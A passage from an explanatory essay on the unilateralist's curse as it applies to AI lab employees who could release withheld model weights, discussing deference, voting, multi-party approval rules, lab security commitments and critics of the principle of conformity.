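An absence of reports could mean that staff accept the pause or that they don't trust the people who receive the reports. An anonymous survey would help show which. If 10% of holders think the pause is a mistake and none has reported that view, the lab has a trust problem, and its most convinced holder may be looking for another way to act on that view.

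People can also apply the discount to decisions that do not call for it. An engineer who notices a fault in a model's safeguards might say nothing because none of their colleagues has complained. But a warning inside the company is reversible and gives others information they can check, so the engineer has little reason to wait for near certainty. Managers can misuse the idea too, by dismissing a critic as the person whose error happens to be largest. Being the outlier is a reason for the critic not to release the model alone, but it does not excuse the manager from answering the critic's argument.

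## Deferring to the judgment of a group

A holder can consider what colleagues' silence implies, discount their own estimate and still be sure that the model should be public. For this case, Bostrom and colleagues also propose moral deference, in which the holder goes on believing that release would be good but lets the group, or somebody with authority over it, decide. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought".

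Deferring to a group is easier than discounting, which works only if people change their beliefs by about the right amount. It also preserves the evidence in dissenters' own judgments, which a vote would lose if they all adopted the majority's opinion beforehand.

Even a silly rule about who decides can remove the group's bias towards acting. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide whether to do so. Nobody would accept this rule, and it offers no protection if that person has poor judgment, but it is much safer than letting anyone act. The table uses the earlier example of five holders whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

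| How the five holders decide | Chance of release if its value is −1 | Chance of no release if its value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One of them decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Only the last method requires them to agree on an estimate. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare deference with the philosopher Joseph Raz's justification of authority. Raz holds that people should accept an authority if following it makes them better at doing what they already have reason to do. On this view, a holder who wants to avoid harm has reason to accept a majority vote, even while thinking the majority is wrong.

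### Sharing reasons and data

Before anyone defers, the holders can compare their evidence and try to agree. To do this fully, they need to know who the others are, have time to talk and be allowed to see the same material. That is difficult at a lab that restricts information. An engineer who maintains the servers may not be allowed to read the biology test results, and a detailed account of what a model can do may itself be dangerous.

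Bostrom and colleagues point out that the disputed action is sometimes sharing information itself. This is less of a problem with model weights, because staff can discuss a model's abilities without giving anyone a copy. A lab could show staff who could release the model a summary of the tests, or let them choose a colleague they trust to read the full results and answer questions. Either option would take staff time and expose sensitive information to a few more people.

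Staff who could release the model may still disagree after reading everything, particularly about what rivals will do. They then need a way to decide that doesn't require agreement.

### Following existing institutions

One option is to follow a law, custom or company procedure that already settles who decides, provided the curse would disappear if everyone followed it. At a lab, this usually means accepting the decision of whoever has authority over releases. This is the easiest option, because the staff who could release the model do not have to find one another or see any restricted information.

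The institution doesn't need legal force. In the early 2000s, some people feared that two published studies could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice before publishing them.

A company's existing procedure for deciding on releases may be biased. Managers may launch a dangerous model because they need revenue, or withhold a useful one because they fear embarrassment. A company's rules also bind only its own staff. If five labs had similar models and each followed its own procedure, the lab most eager to release would decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem with national laws, where the country that thinks best of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

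Where no suitable institution exists, people can delay acting while they create one. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

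A holder who distrusts a lab's procedure could similarly ask for a better one, such as an appeal to an outside panel, and not release the weights in the meantime. The microbiologists had paused their own work, so they had good reason to finish the discussion. Managers who are content to keep a model private may feel less urgency, so the request should include a deadline for their answer.

### Holding a vote

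Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people who could each act alone should press for a majority vote among themselves, accept the result and encourage the others to accept it. The main mathematical argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. When a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, provided that the voters make independent mistakes and each have the same chance, above 50%, of being right.

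Take the earlier group of 15 holders, each right 75% of the time. Their majority is wrong only if at least eight of them are. The chance that exactly k of them are wrong is:

C(15, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(15 − k)

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 15. Adding this up for every k from 8 to 15 gives 1.7%. The same group releases a harmful model 98.7% of the time if everyone acts on their own view, and 43% of the time if they reason perfectly but can't communicate. A vote also keeps a good model private only 1.7% of the time.

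If people are usually wrong, the theorem implies that a majority of them is wrong even more often than one person alone. If each holder is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 79% of the time. Holders could be wrong this often if the answer depends on something they systematically misjudge, such as rivals' plans.

Shared errors are a more likely problem. A secret ballot does not remove them, because the voters may still rely on the same evidence (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

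Suppose all 15 holders rely on an internal briefing that is sound 90% of the time and misleading 10% of the time. Each holder is right 80% of the time when the briefing is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, so each is still right 75% of the time overall. The majority is now wrong 9.9% of the time, almost six times as often as before. When the briefing is misleading, 10 or 11 of the 15 typically vote for the wrong answer, so the result looks like a clear verdict. Even with thousands of voters, the majority would still be wrong about 10% of the time if they had all read the same briefing.

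The damage depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Bostrom and colleagues cite research showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation. But *Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem* finds that when votes are positively correlated, adding members to a jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more makes it more accurate.

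A respected colleague can also cause shared errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* discusses a model in which each voter has some probability of copying an opinion leader. If voters would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a very large group remains reliable only if each copies the leader less than a third of the time. Suppose the head of safety is one of the 15 holders and is right 75% of the time, and each of the others copies that person half the time. The majority is then wrong 22% of the time, hardly better than the 25% for the head of safety alone.

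Holders can still talk before they vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion can make a majority more reliable by giving its members more information. A lab could keep the holders' judgments partly independent by asking everyone for a written opinion before the discussion and having senior staff speak last.

The wording of the ballot matters too, because the theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. "Would publishing the weights do more good than harm?" fits better than "Do you want the weights to be public?", which asks for a preference. Dietrich and Spiekermann also discuss the philosopher David Estlund's objection that voters may be unreliable when one option is much more specific than the other. A choice between "publish in March with the current safeguards" and "anything else" would have this problem. A simple majority may be too low a threshold if a harmful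 release would do far more damage than a good one would do good.

A vote requires someone to compile a list of holders, which would be valuable to a spy. Every holder also has to accept the result. If one of the 15 ignores it and acts on their own opinion, the chance of a harmful release rises from 1.7% to about 26%. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one of five countries wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that excluding that country from the vote might be fair and might encourage countries to comply. At a lab, excluding such a holder would not stop them from releasing the model unless the lab also removed their access.

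### Guessing how a vote would go

Sometimes holders cannot identify one another, or organising a vote would reveal too much. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a holder should then act only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would approve. This requires no meeting or shared documents, and if everyone guessed correctly it would give the same result as a real vote. But the holder most likely to use this rule already favours release, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

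Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. In 1977 Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Repent". *The False Consensus Effect* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reports that those who agreed thought 63.5% of their peers would agree too, while those who refused thought only 23.3% would.

Many later studies have found the same pattern. Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, cite a meta-analysis of 155 tests that found a reliable, moderate effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.31. They also found the effect among American and Korean students on all four of their questions about the future of society. American students who expected a nuclear war within 20 years estimated that 53% of students expected one too, while those who did not expect a war estimated that 31% did. A futility estimate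 is also a forecast, so holders may misjudge how many colleagues share theirs.

The effect also appears in heated disputes. *Exploring motivated reasoning in polarization over the unfolding 2023 judicial reform* surveyed Israelis during a conflict over the powers of their courts. Supporters of the reform thought 51% of people supported it and 32% opposed it, while opponents thought 54% opposed it and 31% supported it. The effect was stronger among people with extreme views. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites evidence that it is also stronger among people in a minority. A holder at a cautious lab who badly wants to publish a model probably has an extreme view and is in the minority.

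In the worst case, imagining a vote would offer no protection. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* asked people about animals and politicians and found that they expected about two thirds of others to share their answers, even when almost nobody did. If all the holders had this bias, each would always expect about 10 of the 15 to agree, so every convinced holder would act and the risk would return to 98.7%.

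However, opinions about a lab's decision are probably less hidden than ideas about animals, and false consensus does not always make people think they are in the majority. In Choi and Cha's study, American students who said they were often depressed estimated that 41% of students would say the same, while the others estimated 28%. A holder who thinks 40% of colleagues favour release, when only 10% do, is badly wrong but would still hold back.

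Some of the effect is also reasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people who know only their own choice should treat it as a sample of one. They err only when they give it more weight than they would give a randomly chosen person's choice.

People can avoid that error when they have better information. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, Engelmann and Strobel (2000) showed people the choices of four randomly selected others and found that participants gave their own choice too little weight. In the 2004 experiment, people in groups of four chose whether to play a lottery, then estimated how many of 12 other people had chosen it. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told them what the rest of their group had chosen, but returned when they had to work this out from their own winnings, which was fairly easy once they thought of it.

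An anonymous staff poll could help, but the lab should post the totals where staff will see them, so that those who could release the model don't have to infer opinion from office conversations. The poll could ask whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm, how likely it is that an equally capable model will be public within six months, and how many colleagues the respondent expects to agree with them. Dissenters could then compare their guess about agreement with the result.

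Even an incomplete poll could settle whether a majority favours release. Suppose 120 of 200 staff reply and 18 of them favour release. If all 80 who did not reply also favoured it, the total would be 98, still less than half the staff.

Polling only the holders might reveal who the dissenters are, so a lab would do better to poll many more people and publish only totals. The result might still encourage a dissenter, who could learn that 120 of 1,000 colleagues agree. Even a majority for release would not justify a holder in acting alone. The imagined vote is for situations in which a real one is impossible, and a lab that can run a poll can also hold a vote or formally review the decision.

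### Who belongs in the group

Everyone who could release the model has to accept the result of the vote, because any one of them could undo it. The voters could be a different group, such as all staff, outside experts or a much wider public.

Bostrom and colleagues begin with the people able to act because they are often easy to identify. A lab's management may know which staff could release a model, though an individual engineer may not. But these staff have access because of their jobs, which may have little to do with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The group may also be biased towards release because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, people who think an initiative is bad may never develop the ability to carry it out. At a lab, someone who refused to work on a dangerous model, or resigned over it, would have no vote.

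Including all staff would bring in some of these people, along with specialists who understand the risks. This would make the vote more accurate only if the extra voters knew enough. Adding 100 employees who were right 52% of the time to the 15 holders would raise the majority's error rate from 1.7% to about 14%, while adding 100 who were right 60% of the time would lower it to about 0.4%. Both figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic for people who share an employer and its briefings. If the cautious employees who spoke to Mills are typical, a staff vote would probably keep the strongest models private.

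Outside experts are less likely to share the company's mistakes. In the briefing example, suppose eight of the 15 voters are outsiders who test the model themselves and are right 75% of the time, regardless of the briefing. The majority's error rate then falls from 9.9% to about 4%. To get this benefit, the lab has to show outsiders confidential results and let them run their own tests. If management chooses experts who already agree with it, or gives them only its own summary, their judgments will be much less independent.

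There is also a moral argument for giving a say to everyone the decision affects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an initiative that any of three people could carry out. Two of them want to, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three would exclude nearly everyone with something to lose. Releasing a powerful model could affect people in every country, so even a national vote would exclude most of them.

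The public may not know enough to judge. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues return to the example of an airborne form of HIV, which nobody could explain to voters without giving away the secret. They suggest imagining that the public knew the secret, then asking whether it would vote for release in the real world, where the secret is still safe. A lab, by contrast, can describe a model's abilities to real voters in general terms without giving them the weights. A holder who only imagines the opinions of millions of strangers can easily fall into false consensus, assuming that they agree with the holder when they don't.

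Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers shows how much the choice of group can matter. The papers revealed that the American military situation in Vietnam was hopeless. Other officials had the clearance to read them, and most presumably did not think that a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept the papers secret.

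Bostrom and colleagues accept that this result may seem wrong. They reply that the group could also include people who were unable to leak the papers. Many outsiders, such as the American public or opponents of the war in other countries, might have voted for disclosure.

This reply may justify Ellsberg's leak, but it creates a loophole. Anyone who expects to lose a vote among colleagues can appeal to a larger group that they imagine would agree. A holder of a powerful model could claim that billions of people would vote for free access to it. To close the loophole, somebody has to choose the group before knowing how it would vote, and for a reason that does not depend on the result.

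There was such a reason in Ellsberg's case. The papers concerned a war the government was fighting in the public's name, so the public was entitled to judge them whether or not it agreed with him. A similar argument could support telling the public, or a regulator, that a lab had hidden serious safety failures. It gives much less support to publishing weights, because people can judge a company's conduct from documents and test results without a copy of the model.

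A holder who has to rely on an imagined vote could imagine it separately for each group. If the other holders, the staff and independent experts would all vote against release, and only the public would vote for it, the case for release depends on the group whose opinion the holder is least able to guess.

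## Requiring several people to agree before a release

Discounting and deferring both rely on a person who is convinced that a model should be released choosing to hold back. Under an approval rule, the lab sets up its systems so that nobody can copy or publish a model's weights until one or more colleagues have agreed. This also stops someone who would not hold back voluntarily, unless they can persuade a colleague.

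### How the threshold changes who decides

When any one person can release a model, whether it is released depends on the group's highest estimate of the value of releasing it. If two people have to agree, it depends on the second-highest estimate, and if k people have to agree, it depends on the k-th highest.

In the earlier example with five estimates, a model whose true value was −10 received estimates of −32, −21, −10, −1 and +14. The second highest is −1, so a rule requiring two people to agree would have kept the model private. When the true value was +10, the second highest estimate was +19, so the same rule would have allowed the release.

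A two-person rule helps much less with the group of 15 who are each right 75% of the time, even if it covers every route to the weights. If release would be harmful, each person has a 25% chance of wrongly favouring it, so on average 3.75 of the 15 do. The chance that nobody favours it is 1.3%, as before, and the chance that exactly one person does is 15 × 0.25 × 0.75^14, or 6.7%. In the other 92% of cases, at least two people favour release, which is enough for it to go ahead.

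| Who has to agree | Chance of release if it is harmful | Chance of no release if it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 15 | 98.7% | about 1 in a billion |
| Any 2 | 92.0% | about 1 in 23 million |
| Any 5 | 31% | 0.01% |
| Any 8, a majority | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Any 9 | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Any 11 | 0.01% | 31% |
| All 15 | about 1 in a billion | 98.7% |
| One fixed approver and any 1 of the other 14 | 24.6% | 25.0% |

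These figures assume that everyone who favours release will act on it. If harmful and good releases are equally likely, and equally important to get right, the best threshold is a majority. If a harmful release would do nine times as much damage as a good one does good, the best threshold is nine people. If it would do 1,000 times as much, the best threshold is still only 11. The threshold rises this slowly because each person who moves from opposing release to favouring it multiplies the odds that it is good by nine.

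That holds only if people make their mistakes independently. The briefing described earlier is misleading 10% of the time, and when it is, each person who relies on it has only a 30% chance of being right. If all 15 rely on it, the chance of a harmful release with a threshold of 11 rises from 0.01% to about 5%. A lab would then gain more from adding one approver with different evidence than from adding several who have read the same briefing.

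### Who chooses the second person

In the last row of the table, a release also needs the consent of two people, but one must be an approver named by the lab. The other can be anyone else in the group. If the approver judges independently, this rule cuts the chance of a harmful release from 92% to 0.25 × (1 − 0.75^14), or 24.6%.

Under the any-two rule, a convinced person can look for an ally among 14 colleagues, and the risk keeps rising towards 100% as more people get access. With a fixed approver, they must persuade one particular person. Somebody in a large group will nearly always want to ask, so the risk depends on the approver's own error rate and stays at about 25% however many people have access.

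Small changes to the procedure can undo much of this:

- If the lab names two approvers and either can consent, perhaps to cover holidays, the risk rises to about 43%.
- If a computer picks a colleague at random for each request, and every convinced person makes one request, the risk is about 52%.
- If the fixed approver simply goes along with the request half the time and judges it independently otherwise, the risk is about 61%.

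The lab should choose the approver, and a refusal should bind everyone until there is new evidence, because otherwise the staff most eager for release can keep asking until someone agrees. Requiring two fixed approvers to consent would lower the risk to about 6%, but would block a good release 44% of the time.

### Unanimity and the spoiler case

If all 15 people have to agree, a harmful release almost never happens, but somebody blocks a good one 98.7% of the time. When any one person can release the model, the chances of releasing a harmful model and withholding a good one are swapped. Bostrom and colleagues call the blocking problem spoiling and treat it as part of the unilateralist's curse. Any one person can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, so the person with the least favourable opinion decides.

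One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that it would hinder peace talks.

Unanimity may also protect less well than it appears to in the table, for the reason Feddersen and Pesendorfer found in juries. Someone who doubts a release may realise that their veto matters only if the other 14 people have all approved, and 14 honest opinions in favour should outweigh one against. But if every doubter reasons this way and approves despite their doubts, the approvals are no longer good evidence in favour of the release.

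With 15 people, this reasoning leads to an equilibrium in which doubters veto about 15% of the time. A harmful release then goes ahead 18% of the time, rather than the one in a billion expected if every doubter vetoed, and a good release is still blocked 43% of the time. A majority rule avoids the problem in this example because a vote changes the outcome only when the other 14 are split seven to seven, and then a person's own opinion is the best guide. A lab that requires unanimity should tell its approvers to report their own judgment, and should collect each person's answer before they see anyone else's.

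A pause that needs every lab's cooperation is another spoiler case. Suppose five labs each independently have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a joint pause would be good. If the pause would be good, the chance that all five agree to it is 0.75^5, or about 24%, so it fails about 76% of the time. If the labs accepted a majority decision, a good pause would fail about 10% of the time.

A lab that doubts the pause can also apply the discount in reverse, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, by supposing that it is the most pessimistic lab and everyone else wants the pause. Four independent opinions in favour and one against make the odds 27 to 1 that the pause is good. But a lab that expects another to refuse loses nothing by signing, so its signature may be weak evidence of what it thinks. Labs also have commercial reasons to refuse that are unrelated to the common good.

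If the pause could begin once four of the five labs had joined, the failure rate would fall to 37%, but one lab would be free to continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that restraint by only some developers could make the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has therefore made some of its commitments depend on its competitors. For example, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment no longer applies if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

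Conditional promises make it easier for a lab to commit before the others do, but they only work if each lab knows what its competitors are doing. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply.

### How the recombinant DNA moratorium held

Scientists have sometimes kept such an agreement without giving anyone a formal veto. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended recombinant DNA research, relying on one another's restraint because any laboratory able to do the experiments could have continued. According to Bostrom and colleagues, they reached both the moratorium and the later guidelines by consensus, not by a vote.

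Several features of the agreement probably made it easier to keep. The moratorium lasted well under a year, ending with the Asilomar conference. The scientists who gave up the work had a say in the terms, and they were negotiating how to resume it safely rather than whether to abandon it. Then in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of American biological research, issued guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants.

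An AI lab could copy some of this. Staff who doubt a pause may accept it more easily if management sets a date for reviewing it and explains what would allow the model to be launched. But consensus alone is a weaker safeguard for model weights than for experiments, because one person who publishes the weights ends the secrecy for everybody. A microbiologist who broke the moratorium would normally have carried out one experiment in one laboratory, and the others could still have held back.

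### Building the rule into the lab's systems

A lab can enforce agreement by giving fewer people access to the model, requiring approval for the access that remains, and monitoring how people use it. RAND (2024) worked out what this would involve after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 current employees of frontier AI companies. Level 3 on its security scale covers insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 2 does not, although RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks at that level.

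For level 3, RAND recommends that several people approve each copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. It would let at most 20 people make copies, with caps of 50 and 100 for two more restricted kinds of access. Nobody would have permanent access. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this requirement, because otherwise one person could rewrite the approval system and copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

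The executive's role is close to that of the fixed approver. In the example where everyone is right 75% of the time, a rule requiring any two of 20 people to agree would still allow a harmful release 98% of the time. Also requiring one executive's consent would reduce this to about 25%.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a lab could not secure them without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The earlier futility example, in which each person has a 2.3% chance of being convinced, suggests that the right number depends on how many people with access must agree to a release.

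| Rule in the futility example | 10 people with access | 100 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 21% | 90% |
| Any two have to agree | 2% | 67% |
| A fixed approver and any one other | 0.4% | 2% |

Cutting access from 100 people to 10 greatly reduces the risk of a release if any two of them can release the model. When a designated person must approve any release, the risk is already low, so a lab could reasonably give more researchers access.

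Monitoring can help people notice a problem before it leads to a release. RAND recommends that software flag unusual activity around the weights, that people check a sample of it, and that staff know they are monitored, which may deter some of them. It also recommends background checks, repeated screening of people with sensitive access, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of those cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest.

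### What the labs have committed to

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes multi-party authorization as a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Staff have to ask a co-worker for time-limited access and give a business reason. This definition doesn't specify who picks the co-worker, and in the example with 15 people, the risk is 92% or 25% depending on who does.

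In October 2024 Anthropic set out non-binding plans to apply multi-party authorization to model weights, give staff only the permissions they needed, and monitor access, according to its online policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Until May 2025, the only insiders its security standard explicitly left out of scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month it excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any whom a state had compromised. The new standard still counted employees among the attackers in scope, but Anthropic promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk", according to the wording quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*.

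In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it introduced under the 2025 standard. The minimum therefore probably still has the same exclusion, which is consistent with the company's 2026 risk reports, where it claimed no protection against sophisticated insiders. The company also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by staff.

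Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. It thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not make a catastrophe much more likely. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. But the company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

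Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, also have to approve each risk report and decide on any launch or development that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the added risk small, they also need the board and the trust to approve the report. That argument is close to the futility argument that might persuade an employee to publish a withheld model.

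OpenAI's public statements are less specific. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying in October 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against insiders and that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a reduction in standing privileges, which resembles Anthropic's rule against permanent access. But removing permanent access does not determine who has to approve a temporary request.

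Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security for more dangerous capabilities, and its 2025 versions measured security by RAND's levels. For some capabilities, they recommended security matching RAND's level 2, which is not designed to stop insiders.

Outsiders can check little of this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's new risk reports and safety roadmap but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers. Every full-time employee receives the complete version, so staff are better placed than the public to ask whether the approval rule covers every route to the weights.

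### Slower research, willing partners and powerful leaders

If 100 researchers each made two requests for approval a day, and a colleague spent five minutes on each, the lab would use about 17 hours of staff time daily, not counting the time researchers spent waiting. An approver with that many requests would be tempted to approve them without checking, which in the earlier example raised the risk from 25% to 61%. RAND suggests giving most researchers tools that let them work with a model without being able to copy its weights. Fewer requests would then need approval, and approvers could check each one properly.

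Stricter security is more expensive and disruptive. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider how to protect a lab's research methods, which someone can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. Defending these methods against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Requiring several people to approve a release of model weights avoids much of this disruption, but it doesn't stop a researcher from explaining a method to a rival.

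Two people can also agree to break the rules together. In the theory, this requires only that two sincere people make the same mistake, without any bribery or plot. Its likelihood depends on what share of the people who are convinced a release is right would act. If only 1% would, the group of 15 has a 3.7% chance of a harmful release when one person is enough, and about a 0.06% chance when any two have to agree. A two-person rule is therefore far more useful against reluctant dissenters than the 92% figure suggests.

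Looking for a partner is risky too. If release would be harmful, each colleague has a 75% chance of recognising this, and might report the approach. But someone who would never act alone may be more willing to act with a friend who agrees, so the 0.06% could be too low. A fixed approver from another team, with no personal tie to the people making requests, would make such agreement less likely.

Leaders are harder to constrain. A chief executive who could release a model alone, and was right 75% of the time, would make a harmful release 25% of the time, about the same as under the fixed-approver rule. The curse does not arise when only one person can act, but then nobody can correct that person's bias, such as one caused by a need for revenue. A second approver helps only if the chief executive cannot dismiss or overrule them. A lab could give the role to a board member or an outside reviewer,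 who would need to see the test results and have the power to refuse.

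## Judging when deference is the wrong rule

Discounting, deference and approval rules all make it harder for one person to release a model. These rules help only if people would otherwise act alone too often, which several critics doubt.

### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the first objection, which is that the world might be no better off if everyone in the past had followed the principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them.

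Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that the 2013 version of the unilateralist's curse paper mentioned Galileo, who on one reading of the principle should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun. Hornbein adds Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm; Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands; Oskar Schindler, who rescued people from the Nazis; and Harriet Tubman, who rescued people from slavery.

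Few of these people were in the position of a holder whose colleagues mean well. The Nazis and the slaveholders did not share Schindler's and Tubman's idea of the common good, and a commenter under Hornbein's post makes much the same point about Galileo and the Church. Semmelweis's handwashing was reversible, since his colleagues could have stopped if it had made no difference. Petrov declined to treat a warning as genuine when doing so might have started a nuclear war, so his case better supports hesitating before an irreversible step than taking one.

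Bostrom and colleagues suggest two explanations for the record. People may remember the successes better than the failures, as discussed earlier. Past societies may also have put strong pressure on people not to act alone. Scholars, for example, may have been far too deferential to authority. The curse would then have offset that pressure and brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. Even if the curse did net good in the past, it could still do harm wherever such pressure is weak.

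"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues only for a presumption in favour of that principle, which is decisive where the curse is stronger than whatever else holds people back. It suggests that science may now be such a field, because scientists win prizes for being original and first. AI researchers come from that culture, but a lab also binds them with contracts, secrecy rules and shares in the company.

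### Whether other pressures already cancel the curse

Hornbein thinks the benefits of acting alone still far outweigh the costs in most areas. He argues that people are already discouraged from it by the instinct to conform, loyalty to friends and groups, and punishments that range from lost promotions to lawsuits and prison, and that the principle of conformity would only add to these pressures. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests more mildly that people may already conform by about the right amount without realising it. If so, anyone who also followed the principle deliberately would be too cautious.

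In the earlier example, each holder is right 75% of the time. If a harmful release would do as much harm as a good one does good, a group of 15 such holders gets the best results when about 15% of those convinced that release is right act on that belief. Perfectly rational holders would restrain themselves to that extent, but a fear of prosecution that stopped the other 85% would work just as well. The best share falls to about 2.2% with 100 holders and about 0.4% with 500.

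If only 1% of convinced holders would act, the figure invented earlier, the holders at a lab with 15 of them are much more restrained than they need to be. They would release a harmful model 3.7% of the time but fail to release a good one 89% of the time. The 1% figure is about right for 220 holders and too high for 500. Hornbein could therefore be right about one lab and wrong about another with the same culture but more holders.

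His argument is much weaker when the stakes are unequal. If a harmful release does at least three times as much damage as a good one does good, the best share is zero for any number of holders. In that case, fear cannot make holders too reluctant to release the model, but it can still stop them from giving useful warnings.

Fear is also a poor way of selecting who acts, because the people it fails to deter are not especially likely to be right. It deters a careful engineer with a family to support more than someone who is about to resign, or who is so certain that they would accept going to prison.

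*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how people behave. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered scenarios, while members of the public played economic games. Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also avoided sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from acting when it looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. But fear of responsibility made this less common when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

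A lab with a dozen holders and a dangerous model resembles that last case. A real holder also has more reason to hold back than someone in a scenario or a game, because their career is at risk. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team asked the three safety researchers it later fired to unlock their personal phones. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". OpenAI says it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. Either way, staff now know they can lose their jobs for far less than publishing a model.

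A lab could learn more by reviewing models it once withheld and now considers safe to release. It could ask staff anonymously whether they thought the models were safe to release at the time and whether they told anyone. If many were right but stayed silent, the pressures to defer are probably too strong. Attempts to get round the approval rule would suggest that the curse is the greater danger. An absence of attempts would not show which danger is greater, since it could result from strong pressures or from having very few people able to release the model.

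Hornbein makes an exception for weapons technology, which he accepts warrants particular caution. He says that its harms are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. The second claim is doubtful, because Theodore Hall and the staff of *The Progressive* disclosed nuclear secrets for what they said was the common good. Another commenter under the post proposes a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to moral deference. This compromise preserves much of what Hornbein values, since a new idea usually begins with somebody saying something unpopular.

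### Where institutions catch mistakes

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Most cities could afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, but he doubts any would do so against the rest of the world's wishes. Countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations, in which they have to share information and compare estimates.

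Many institutions also work well when individuals are too optimistic. Armstrong argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. An employee who tells management that a withheld model should be public is in a similar position, because other people will check the claim before anything irreversible happens, but an employee who publishes the weights skips those checks.

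Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. Rare disasters leave little data, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. This spread of estimates had the largest effect on the risk in the earlier calculations. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, whose designer he thinks should have taken much more care because governments in the 1920s could not control pollution effectively. With new technologies, he worries most about large companies, which can reach so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw a popular but harmful product.

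He gave future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. A withheld frontier model now fits that description fairly well, and California's weak reporting rules are some evidence of this.

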